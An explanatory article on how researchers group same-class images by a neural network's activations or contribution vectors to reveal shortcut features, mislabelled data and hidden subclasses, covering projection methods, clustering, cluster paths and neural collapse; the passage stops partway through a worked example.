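# Finding same-class images that a neural network recognises by different visual features

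## What it means for same-class images to rely on different features

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "horse", "canoe" or "hummingbird". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the label. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a public collection with more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

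Training only scores the predicted label, so a network can recognise a horse by its shape in one photograph and by a photographer's tag in the corner of another. Researchers look for such differences by recording the network's internal responses to all the training images of one class, reducing these records to a few dimensions and grouping the images. The groups can reveal that a classifier needs the tag, and so will fail on horses without one. They can also reveal wrong labels and kinds of object that the labels don't distinguish.

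### From pixels to a class score

A network consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. The small computing elements of a layer are called units, and the number a unit outputs for a given image is its activation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in InceptionV1, a classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2014. It reports early units that respond to edges and curves, and later ones that respond to floppy ears or wheels. The list of all activations in one layer is the image's representation at that layer.

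The penultimate layer is the last one before the class scores, and from there the arithmetic is simple. Every class has one weight for each penultimate unit. The network multiplies each activation *a* by the matching weight *w*, adds up the products and adds a constant for the class, the bias *b*:

logit = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The result is the logit, the raw score for that class. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes logits as the evidence for each class. A last step turns the logits of all classes into probabilities that sum to one, and people usually call the winning class's probability the classifier's confidence.

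Adding up the products discards the information about where the score came from. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore keep them apart, as a list with one entry per unit:

contribution vector = (w₁a₁, w₂a₂, …, wₙaₙ)

The list's entries add up exactly to the logit minus the bias. In the network that Neuhaus and colleagues studied, the list has 2,048 entries, some of which can be negative because a unit may lower a class's logit.

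### Two routes to the same score

Suppose a network has a bias of zero and only two penultimate units, one that responds to the shape of a horse and one that responds to a source tag. The numbers below are invented, but a real classifier has recognised horse photographs by a source tag.

| | Animal shape | Source tag | Logit for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for "horse" | 2.0 | 0.5 | |
| Shape photos: activations | 2.0 | 0.4 | |
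| Shape photos: contributions | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Tag photos: activations | 0.1 | 8.0 | |
| Tag photos: contributions | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Photographs in both sets score 4.2 for "horse". If the only rival class is "cow", with a logit of 1.2 for every photograph, the network gives "horse" a probability of 95% each time. It classifies every photograph correctly and with the same confidence, so neither accuracy nor confidence separates the two sets. The contribution vectors do separate them, because (4.0, 0.2) and (0.2, 4.0) point in almost perpendicular directions. Their average, (2.1, 2.1), doesn't match any photograph in either set, so a summary of the whole class can miss the split.

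Suppose erasing the tag sets the tag unit to zero and changes nothing else. The "horse" score for the shape photos drops from 4.2 to 4.0, and the network still gives "horse" a probability of 94%. For the tag photos, the score drops to 0.2 and the probability falls to 27%, so the network answers "cow".

### Appearance, representation and reliance

We can say that a network recognises same-class images by different features only if its decision depends on different features for different images. Differences in how the images look, or in how the network represents them, are not enough to show this.

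How different two images of the same class look is a poor guide to whether a network recognises them by different features. Members of a class often look unlike each other. A grocery store, for example, may appear as rows of produce or as a storefront (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*). Yet the network may score such pictures in much the same way. In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each image that, in networks with a simple linear last step, equals the contribution vector up to a constant factor. Two dog photographs that looked quite different had nearly the same vector. In the ImageNet test of a ResNet, a common type of classifier, same-class images had an average similarity of 0.96 in their contributions and 0.88 in their activations, where 1 means that two vectors point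 the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

So images of one class tend to differ more in their activations than in what those activations contribute to the class score. This is expected, because a weight near zero shrinks any difference in the activation it multiplies. However, a small group of images could still rely on different features even though the average similarity is high. If 1% of a class had contribution vectors perpendicular to all the rest, the average would fall by only about 0.02.

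Activations alone show what a network represents, but not what its decision depends on. Suppose the network in the horse example has a third unit that responds to snow on the ground and has a weight of zero for "horse". Its activation might be 6.0 for winter photographs and 0 for summer ones. Sorting the photographs by their activations would then produce a clear winter group, even though the snow added nothing to the "horse" score.

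*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes the information an observer can read out of a representation from the information later computation uses, and warns against treating the first as evidence of the second. *VisionLogic* (2025) found that features in four image models were often active in an image without belonging to the small set sufficient to reproduce the prediction.

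Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the information present in a vision transformer with the information it uses. This type of network cuts an image into square patches and carries one vector for each patch, plus a summary vector from which it computes the answer. They trained theirs to count simple shapes. To find out what information was present, they trained a small classifier to read the count from a single vector. To find out what the network used, they copied vectors from its run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed. In the final layers, the small classifier read the count from the vectors of the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those vectors did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the small classifier was much less accurate on the object patches, but swapping their vectors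 did change the answer. This shows that activations can sort images cleanly without affecting the output, but the experiment covered only one model, artificial images and 20 image pairs, so it cannot show how common this mismatch is in ordinary classifiers.

To show that a network relies on a feature, you have to change the feature and see how the network's score changes. *DiG-IN* (2023) did this with generated variants of training photographs. Changing the water and foam around a great white shark, while keeping the shark much the same, could significantly raise or lower the network's confidence in "great white shark".

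Contribution vectors measure reliance more closely than activations do, because they account exactly for the last step of the calculation, but they still have two limitations. First, each entry belongs to a single unit, and a unit can respond to several different things. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Two images could therefore have equal entries because of different visual features. Second, the network's decision depends on how the scores for different classes compare. A unit that adds 4.0 to the scores for both "horse" and "cow" has a large entry in the contribution vector for "horse" but does not help decide between the two classes.

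### Why a group appears

If the sorting produces a distinct group within a class, the cause may be the labels, the photographs, the network or the sorting method itself, and the right response depends on which it is.

Systematic labelling errors are one cause. In ImageNet, the class "tiger cat" should contain striped domestic cats. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, ran a separate model on the class's training images. It classified almost a quarter of them as tigers, which the researchers consider a reliable estimate of the true share. ImageNet has a separate class for tigers, so tigers labelled "tiger cat" are mislabelled. Random errors across many kinds of object would be much less likely to form a group.

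A group can also be a subclass, a meaningful kind that the labels do not record. For example, "jay" covers several species of bird. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, had experts examine ImageNet's validation images (a smaller set for checking trained models) and report that 62% of the "jay" pictures show one species, the blue jay. A class can therefore contain distinct groups even when every label is correct. Subclasses are not always easy to distinguish from wrong labels. Kisel and colleagues found many kayaks among the training images for "canoe", and ImageNet has no class for kayaks. Whether these images are errors or a subclass depends on how one defines a canoe.

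Some features are shortcuts, which go with the label in the training data without defining the class. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in about 15% of the training images for "hummingbird" and part of one in another 15%. They also found photographs of feeders with no hummingbird that four different classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Accuracy on ordinary test images may not reveal this fault, because the feeder leads to the right answer whenever a hummingbird is also present. Sorting the training images within the class can reveal it, but only if some of them contain the shortcut and others do not.

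Many groups reflect only ordinary variety in viewpoint, colour or distance. Olah and colleagues traced separate pathways in InceptionV1 for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. Over three layers the two pathways inhibit each other, and then both feed units that respond to a head facing either way. Sorting images by activations from the separate pathways might well split them by direction. That split would reflect a real difference in features, but it wouldn't need fixing. Because the later units respond in much the same way to both directions, the choice of layer affects which groups appear.

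Finally, a group may be an artifact of the method used to find it. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) generated 500 random points in 100 dimensions, with no groups among them, and applied t-SNE, a popular technique for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map. At one setting, the map showed dramatic clusters.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Choose a vector for each image. Run all the training images of the class through the network and record the penultimate activations, the contribution vector or some other score of what drove the prediction. Groups based on activations can only show differences in representation.
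2. Project the vectors. Reduce the hundreds or thousands of numbers per image to a few, often two, in a way that tries to keep similar images close together.
3. Group the images. A clustering method collects those that lie near one another, either in the projection or in the original space.
4. Inspect each group. Look at its images side by side, note what they share and the rest of the class lacks, and write down which cause seems likely.
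5. Test the suspected feature. Remove it, add it or change it while leaving the rest of the image alone, and compare how far the class score moves inside and outside the group.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) followed similar steps on InceptionV1 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, but they compared classes with each other and averaged the activations over a grid instead of clustering them. They projected activations from a million training images to two dimensions and generated a picture for each grid cell showing what the activations there responded to. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching of a baseball as much as a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

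To test this guess from inspection, they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". They then tested sets of ten patches, based on this and similar guesses, on 1,000 training images per class. The label switched to the intended class in about two images out of five. For comparison, they also pasted in patches of random noise, because covering part of a whale could lower its score whatever the patch showed.

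## Projecting activations and clustering them within one class

In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015), Wei, Zhou and colleagues made an early attempt to sort the images of one class by a network's activations. They clustered images by their penultimate-layer activations and called the groups "styles", which differed in scale, viewing angle, colour and content. They also gave a geometric reason to expect such variety. Because logits are weighted sums of these activations, if two images have the same top class, any weighted average of their activation vectors has it too. A class therefore fills a region of the activation space, and two of its images can lie far apart.

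A year later, Nguyen and colleagues set out a complete procedure. They used the word "facet" for each kind of image that activates a unit.

### The 2016 procedure

The network was a variant of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. It has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), which apply the same units at every position in the image, and three fully connected ones (fc6 to fc8), in which each unit receives input from the whole layer before. The last, fc8, holds the logits, so fc7 is the penultimate layer. For a class such as "bell pepper", Nguyen and colleagues took these steps:

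1. Run all of the roughly 1,300 training images of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations in fc7.
2. Reduce each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA).
3. Reduce the 50 numbers to two with t-SNE, which gives a flat map with one point per image.
4. Divide the map into ten groups with a clustering method, k-means.
5. In each group, average the pixels of the 15 images nearest the centre.
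6. Starting from this blurred average, change the pixels little by little to raise the logit of the class.

The first four steps produce the groups, and the last two produce a synthetic picture of each. For the last step, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly computed how each pixel affects the logit and adjusted the pixels accordingly, while smoothing the image to keep it natural. From a random start, this tends to mix pieces of different facets, such as red and green peppers. Starting from the average image supplies the colours and layout of one facet. They also tried single images and averages of 50, 100 and 200, and found that averaging 15 images worked best.

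### What the groups contained

The bell pepper images fell into groups by colour, number and setting: a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. "Grocery store" contained rows of produce, storefronts and a scene with a cashier. "Movie theater" contained rows of seats, and facades by day and by night. Most of these differences are ordinary variation among correctly labelled images.

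Two synthetic pictures made to raise the "grocery store" logit received the top labels "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. Many training photographs of grocery stores show rows of apples or artichokes and could just as well be labelled with the name of the produce. When the procedure started from a photograph of a fish on grass in the class "fishing reel", it drew more fish instead of a reel. This suggests that fish raise the "fishing reel" score, although it is a single example.

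One group contained stuffed peppers, but the picture that started from their average showed no stuffing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the "bell pepper" unit may respond little or not at all to stuffing. If so, stuffed peppers form a group in the representation even though the network recognises them by the same features as other peppers. Alternatively, whole peppers may be so common in the training images that the pixel changes lead to them from almost any starting image.

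The researchers applied the same procedure to units inside the network, using the 1,000 validation images that activated each unit most. Units in conv1 and conv2 had no noticeably different facets. From conv3 upward, facets first differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of object. One fc6 unit responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. The researchers could not tell whether the unit represents something like "underwater" or whether their groups had mixed several facets.

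All this evidence comes from one old network and consists mostly of pictures, some of them hand-picked. Nguyen and colleagues set the number of groups by hand and considered the true number an open question. They also warned that the largest group in a class may just be leftover images that k-means failed to divide.

Later researchers changed several parts of the procedure. *Feature Visualization* describes starting from average images as having had "limited success" and proposes generating several pictures at once with a penalty for similarity between them, which needs no clustering. However, the penalty can introduce unrelated details such as eyes, and the article notes that clustering real images can separate facets more naturally. Other work kept the clustering but projected the activations to more than two dimensions, skipped the projection, or used activations from several layers.

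### How the projections work

PCA finds the directions along which the images differ most. Let *x* be an image's activation vector minus the average vector of the class. The first direction is the vector *u* of length 1 that maximises

variance along u = average of (u · x)² over all images

The second direction maximises variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. An image's new coordinates are its positions along these directions. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, note that no other linear mapping to the same number of dimensions keeps more variance or reconstructs the original vectors with less error. Researchers often use PCA to reduce data to between 10 and 100 dimensions before further analysis.

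A direction can have high variance without affecting the class score. In the invented horse classifier with units for animal shape, source tag and snow, suppose that half the photographs are tag photos, the other half are shape photos, and half of each group show snow. The variance along the line that separates the two groups is 15.3 and the variance of the snow unit is 9, so the first principal component captures the tag. If the snow unit's activation in winter photographs were 10 instead of 6, its variance would be 25 and the first component would capture snow, even though the snow unit's weight for "horse" is zero. Class-weighted PCA is one way to take the weights into account.

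t-SNE preserves neighbours instead of variance. In the version that van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced, the algorithm first turns the distances *d* between images into probabilities. The probability that image *i* would pick image *j* as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) ÷ Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

where *k* runs over all images other than *i*. The width σᵢ determines how far the neighbourhood of image *i* reaches. The user sets it indirectly by choosing a perplexity, an effective number of neighbours that is the same for every image. (Formally, it is 2 to the power of the distribution's entropy in bits.) An image with 30 equally likely neighbours has a perplexity of 30, and typical values lie between 5 and 50. The algorithm then combines p(j|i) and p(i|j) into a single value p(i,j) for the pair.

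On the map, where two points lie a distance *D* apart, the matching value q(i,j) is proportional to 1/(1 + D²). The algorithm moves the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ p(i,j) × log(p(i,j) / q(i,j))

This objective penalises drawing two close neighbours far apart much more than drawing two unrelated images close together, so the map preserves neighbourhoods better than large distances.

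Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the curve 1/(1 + D²), where D is the distance between two points on the map, because a flat map has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance apart, but on a flat map only three can. The earlier version of the method used the bell curve exp(−D²), which crowded points together in the middle of the map. A similarity of one hundredth of the maximum corresponds to a map distance of about 2 under the bell curve and about 10 under the newer curve. The longer distances open visible gaps between groups, but they also make the width of a gap an unreliable measure of how different two groups are.

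UMAP, a third method, also works from neighbours. As *UMAP* (2018) describes, the algorithm links each image to its *k* nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1:

w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(i,j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, which therefore always gets a weight of 1. The algorithm sets σᵢ so that an image's weights add up to log₂ k, or 4 for 16 neighbours. It then merges the two directions of each link into a single weight, *v* = w(i→j) + w(j→i) − w(i→j) × w(j→i), so that two weights of 0.5 become 0.75. On the map, a similarity *s* again falls with distance, and the algorithm minimises the cross-entropy between the two:

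Σ [v × log(v / s) + (1 − v) × log((1 − v) / (1 − s))]

In *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022), the first term pulls linked images together, and the second pushes unlinked ones apart.

UMAP's number of neighbours matters for small groups. Low values preserve fine detail but tend to break the data into many pieces, while high values average the detail away. With 30 neighbours, an image from a subclass of ten photographs has at least 21 neighbours from outside its subclass. A second setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly points can pack on the map. Both t-SNE and UMAP can create, merge or distort groups.

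### How the clustering methods work

k-means looks for *k* centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each image to its nearest centre. It starts with provisional centres, assigns every image to the closest one, moves each centre to the average of its images and repeats until nothing changes. The method is fast, but the user has to choose *k*, and every image ends up in a group even if it resembles none of them. k-means also favours round groups of similar width and may cut a long one in two.

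A Gaussian mixture describes the images as *k* overlapping clouds, each with its own centre μ, shape Σ and share π of the images:

density(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + πₖN(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

*N* is the multidimensional bell curve. The fitting algorithm alternates between computing the probability that each image belongs to each cloud and refitting the clouds using those probabilities. An image can belong 60% to one cloud and 40% to another, which suits a photograph with both a clear horse and a source tag. Clouds can also be long or narrow, but describing the shape of one cloud in 50 dimensions takes 1,275 numbers, about as many as there are training images in an ImageNet class. The user therefore has to restrict the shapes or work in fewer dimensions.

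Density clustering groups images that lie close together, in regions separated by emptier space, and leaves the remaining images ungrouped. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) chose HDBSCAN, a density clustering method, because the number of groups in a layer is not known in advance. They kept its default minimum of five images per group.

*An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) compared several clustering methods on 26 image datasets, using representations from networks trained on ImageNet, and measured how well the groups matched human labels. Agglomerative clustering, which starts with single images and repeatedly merges the closest groups, performed slightly better than the other methods when given the number of groups. HDBSCAN performed worst, partly because it often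 left half the images ungrouped. This is a serious drawback for describing a whole class, but less so for finding a few tight sets of suspicious images.

### Choosing the number of groups

A common guide is the silhouette score, which compares how close an image is to its own group and to the next one:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is the image's average distance to the other members of its group, and *b* is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A value near 1 means the image is well inside its group, 0 means it is on a border, and a negative value means it is closer to another group. To choose the number of groups, one clusters the images into two groups, then three, then four, and keeps the number with the highest average silhouette.

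Suppose six images lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. Splitting them into two groups of three gives an average silhouette of 0.87. Moving the image at 12 into a third group lowers the average to 0.51, because an image alone in its group scores 0 by convention and the image at 11 is now as close to another group as to its own. The score is therefore higher for two groups than for three. However, the silhouette is only defined for two or more groups, so it cannot show that a class has no distinct groups. A class that varies smoothly from close-ups to distant views will still have a "best" number of groups.

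Lowe and colleagues found that clusterings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with human labels, especially when they computed the score after a UMAP projection. They recommend the score as a guide when labels are missing. Their results are weaker evidence for using it within a single class, because they tested datasets with many labels, and agreement depended on how fine the labels were. On iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs, the clusters matched broad categories well but explained at most 10% of the information in the species labels. Separating the species within the class "jay" is more like matching species labels than broad categories.

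A group can be meaningful even if it doesn't match the labels. In photographs of house numbers, Lowe and colleagues saw groups that followed the colour and font of the digits more than which digit was in the centre, which was the official label.

### Clustering before or after projection

Nguyen and colleagues applied k-means to the t-SNE map, so any false gap in the map could produce a false group. Bäuerle and colleagues instead clustered the full activation vectors, arguing that projecting to two or three dimensions loses a lot of information.

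Lowe and colleagues found that reducing representations with UMAP before clustering gave better agreement with labels than leaving them unreduced or reducing them with PCA. This held for every clustering method except spectral clustering, which has a similar reduction built in. They recommend reducing to 50 dimensions rather than to a two-dimensional map, though anything from 5 to 200 worked about equally well. They take these results as a sign that the representations lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the network has units. But they chose these settings by how well the clusters matched labels in datasets of ten or more classes, so a within-class study would need its own comparison.

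De Bodt and colleagues point out that clustering can distort data more than a map does, because it forces the data into separate groups even where the variation is continuous. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* tried k-means and two other clustering methods in place of a grid on the map, but the resulting pictures were harder to interpret, though this was a subjective judgement. A cautious compromise is to cluster in an intermediate number of dimensions, use the flat map only for viewing, and check whether the groups also appear in the unprojected vectors.

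### Projecting one class or all classes

If PCA reduces the activations from all 1,000 ImageNet classes to 50 directions, most of these will probably separate dogs from cars and food, and the difference between two species of jay may be lost. Running PCA on the jays alone leaves all 50 directions for differences among jays. The activation atlas researchers also made separate maps for single classes. For these, t-SNE generally worked better than UMAP, which they used for the full atlas, and they suspected this was because the data was sparser.

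The researchers also had to decide which activations belong to a class. In one version, they kept only activations that supported that class more than any other. For "snorkel", this can leave out activations for the fish around the swimmer, because fish may support another class more strongly even though they also raise the "snorkel" score. Selecting activations by how much they contribute to the "snorkel" score can keep the fish, which makes it the safer choice for anyone looking for shortcuts.

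A joint projection has the advantage of showing what a group resembles outside its class. For example, tigers mislabelled "tiger cat" should lie near correctly labelled tigers. A joint projection can also expose a feature that nearly every image in a class shares. Bäuerle and colleagues found a group of images of people holding fish when they examined a late layer of a ResNet. They then looked at the training images for the fish class "tench", and almost all showed people holding the fish. Clustering the tench photographs alone would be unlikely to reveal this, because too few of them show the fish without a person to form a contrasting group.

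However, joint projections need enough images per class. Bäuerle and colleagues mostly used 1% of the training images for the ImageNet networks, or about 12 per class. With a minimum group size of five, a subclass would need to make up around 40% of its class to form its own group.

### Following images through several layers

Earlier layers can show differences that have disappeared by the penultimate layer. However, a convolutional unit outputs a number for every position in the image, so the unadjusted vectors would differ between a bird on the left and the same bird on the right. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore averaged each unit's outputs over all positions, and sometimes also included the standard deviation. They could then follow single images from layer to layer. In one ResNet, a photograph of a moving van was grouped first with objects in nature, then with vehicles, and finally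 with other moving vans.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, used clustering to give each image a label. They ran k-means separately in several layers and recorded the image's group number in each. An image with the path 2→5→1 belongs to group 2 in the first chosen layer, group 5 in the second and group 1 in the third.

They tested the method on a small network with a shortcut that they had planted. In training, they usually added a red patch to photographs of cats and a blue patch to photographs of dogs. The network scored 96.5% on test images with the same patches, but only 54% when the patch colours were random. Nearly all of about 10,000 images followed one of three paths:

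| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,531 | 41 | almost all red |
| 0→1→1→1 | 52 | 4,526 | almost all blue |
| 1→0→0→2 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

Within the cat class, most images followed the red path, but 52 followed the path of the dogs, and at least 50 of these had a blue patch. The grouping therefore picked out cats that the network processed using a different feature. However, the patch was an unusually strong and simple cue, and real shortcuts may be harder to separate.

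A second network classified celebrity portraits by hair colour. Among the portraits it labelled "gray hair", one path contained men with dark grey hair in formal suits, while another contained men and women in pictures with yellow or pink tints. Two of the "blond hair" paths differed only in the first chosen layer. One contained mostly women with darker blond hair against warm backgrounds, and it included several brown-haired people whom the network had wrongly labelled blond. The other contained people with platinum-blond hair against black or white backgrounds, and none of the images displayed was mislabelled. Kroeger and Bindschaedler think that the background colour contributed to the errors, but the paths alone cannot show this.

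The number of possible paths is the product of the number of groups in each layer, so it grows quickly. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the researchers used 20 groups in each of three layers and 100 in the last, which allows 800,000 paths. Only 28,712 occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images.

To choose the number of groups per layer, they trained a simple model to predict the network's answer from the path and stopped adding groups when the predictions no longer improved much. This criterion works across classes but not within one, because if the network gives every image the same label, a single group already predicts it perfectly. The simple model would instead have to predict something that varies within the class, such as the logit.

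An image can take a different cluster path and still get the same answer. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled the portraits, about 22% of the group assignments changed under the strongest distortions, while accuracy stayed near 90%. They describe cluster paths as evidence of correlation, not of cause.

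## Why a trained network keeps differences between images of one class

Grouping works only if images of one class produce different activations in the network, but training does not directly encourage these differences. Every horse photograph has the same label, and the training error (the loss) is lowest when the network assigns each one a probability near 100% for "horse". A network could do this by giving all horse photographs the same penultimate activations. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported that networks come close to this when training continues after they classify every training image correctly. They called this neural collapse.

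### What neural collapse predicts

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, list its four parts:

1. In the penultimate layer, the images of a class converge to the class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the average of all classes, become equally long and spread out evenly. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), which for ten classes means an angle of about 96 degrees.
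3. The weights of each class point in the same direction as its average.
4. The network gives each image the label of the nearest class average.

The first part matters most for grouping. The usual measure of it is

NC1 = (1/K) × trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where Σ_W describes the variation within classes, Σ_B describes the variation between class averages, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. With a single activation, this is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, and then by K. Complete collapse means that NC1 is zero.

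If all images of a class had the same activations in the penultimate layer, those activations couldn't be used to separate the images into groups. Their contribution vectors would also be the same, because each is the activations multiplied by the same weights. However, the network could still recognise the images by different features. For example, an earlier layer might have one unit for animal shape and another for a source tag, both feeding a single "horse" unit. That unit would then have the same activation for photographs recognised by the shape and for those recognised by the tag.

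Partial collapse is much less of a problem, because grouping the images of one class depends on the distances between those images, while NC1 compares the spread of a class with the distances between classes. The silhouette score, for example, stays the same if every distance shrinks by a factor of 1,000. A class can therefore look like a single dot on a map of all classes and still show clear groups on a map of its own.

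In practice, networks collapse to different degrees. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks more than 3,900 times on simple image collections, and NC1 never reached exactly zero. In one comparison of six training algorithms, it fell by between 96% and 99.5%. Collapse was generally stronger with more weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Zhao and colleagues argue that AdamW, a popular training algorithm, prevents full collapse, but their argument is more about the last layer's weights than the spread within classes. NC1 fell to 0.01 in one AdamW run, so you can't tell how much within-class variation is left from the algorithm alone.

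Networks trained on larger and more varied datasets keep more variation within each class. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that collapse does not fully emerge on ImageNet. It cites earlier measurements in which the ratio of within-class to between-class variation was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet.

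Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for collapse on two text datasets and two image datasets with known shortcuts. The image datasets were Waterbirds, which contains land birds and water birds, mostly in front of matching backgrounds, and CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits that the network sorts into blond and not blond. NC1 dropped in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. However, they used 100,352 numbers per image, which suggests that they kept a separate activation for each position in the image. Some of the variation they measured may therefore come from where things appear in the image, and averaging over positions would remove it.

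### The merged CIFAR-10 experiment

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether the variation that remains after collapse is meaningful. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs without regard to meaning, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label. They then trained a small network, ResNet-18, using only the five merged labels.

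By the usual measures, the network's penultimate-layer vectors collapsed to five points, one for each merged class. The researchers computed the average squared distance between these vectors for every pair of original classes. Under complete collapse, an airplane image should be as close to a dog image in the same merged class as to another airplane image. But images from the same original class remained closer together, even long after the network had stopped making errors on the training images. t-SNE maps of each merged class showed its two original classes as separate clusters, and they were still separate after 1,000 passes through the training data.

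To measure how much of the original labelling survived, Yang and colleagues took these steps:

1. Reduce the penultimate vectors of each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE.
2. Split each merged class into two groups with k-means, which gives ten groups in total.
3. Treat the groups as labels and train a linear classifier to predict them from the penultimate vectors.
4. Test this classifier on new images with the original ten labels, using whichever matching of groups to classes gives the highest accuracy.

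The accuracy was above 93%, about the same as for a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The remaining variation therefore matched real kinds of object, even in images outside the training set. The researchers knew that each merged class contained exactly two kinds, which made the test easier.

Yang and colleagues attribute the result to visual similarity, which mostly shapes the representation early in training, and to the labels, whose effect becomes visible later. They also ran the reverse experiment, randomly splitting each of the ten original classes into two labels. The network first formed ten clusters instead of twenty, and traces of those ten were still visible at the end of training.

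They also proved a version of this for a much simpler network with one hidden layer. The data came from four well-separated clouds of points, two for each label. After a limited number of training steps, two points from the same cloud had far more similar representations than two points from different clouds with the same label. The main step of the proof is showing that the hidden units align with the centres of the clouds more than with the noise in individual points. The theorem applies only when there are far more input dimensions than training examples, and it doesn't show that the separation lasts through long training.

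Differences can also survive because the last layer has far fewer outputs than inputs. A ResNet-18 trained on five labels maps 512 penultimate units to five logits, so the activations can vary along at least 507 independent directions without changing any logit. The loss therefore does not directly push two images together along these directions, though other parts of training, such as weight decay, may still do so.

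*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a model that learned to match photographs of organisms with their taxonomic names. Differences within a species were perpendicular to differences between species. The model was trained on far more species than it had dimensions (768), whereas studies of neural collapse usually assume fewer classes than dimensions.

### When the structure fades

The merged classes were an easy case because an airplane looks nothing like a dog. Yang and colleagues tested a harder case with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are officially grouped into 20 broader categories. A ResNet-18 trained on the broad labels separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses, pickup trucks and trains, but it mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. The network separated the 100 classes much better when the researchers merged them at random instead.

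Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) found the same contrast on parts of ImageNet in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*. They trained networks on 13 broad categories, each containing four ImageNet classes, and clustered the validation images within each category. The clusters matched the hidden classes only weakly when the categories were natural, but much better when the classes were shuffled among the categories. They suggest that a network can either learn features that all the subclasses share or learn separate features for each and combine them. Shared features may be enough for a natural category, but a category of unrelated objects may require separate ones.

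Groups that look very different are easier to find than groups that look alike. Tigers labelled "tiger cat" look quite different from domestic cats, but two species of jay may end up mixed together. It is harder to predict whether horse photographs with a source tag will separate from those without one, because the two groups look alike except in one corner.

Yang and colleagues found the separation in ResNets and in DenseNet, another common design, but not in VGG, an older convolutional design without ResNet's shortcut connections. VGG mixed the original classes even early in training, and the researchers could not explain why. Learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay also affected how clear the structure was.

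### What an accuracy gap implies

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, give a separate argument that some subclasses must differ inside the network. The last step of a classifier is the same for every image, so its answer depends only on the penultimate vector. If two subclasses of one class had the same distribution of vectors, the network would classify the same share of each correctly. A difference in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ. In symbols:

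|accuracy₁ − accuracy₂| ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the shares of the two subclasses that fall in any one region of the activation space. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The inequality holds because the vectors the network classifies correctly form one such region.

Sohoni and colleagues work through a case with two equally large subclasses and accuracies of 90% and 60%. With 100 images in each, the outcome is:

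| | First subclass | Second subclass | Share from the larger subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 40 | 80% |

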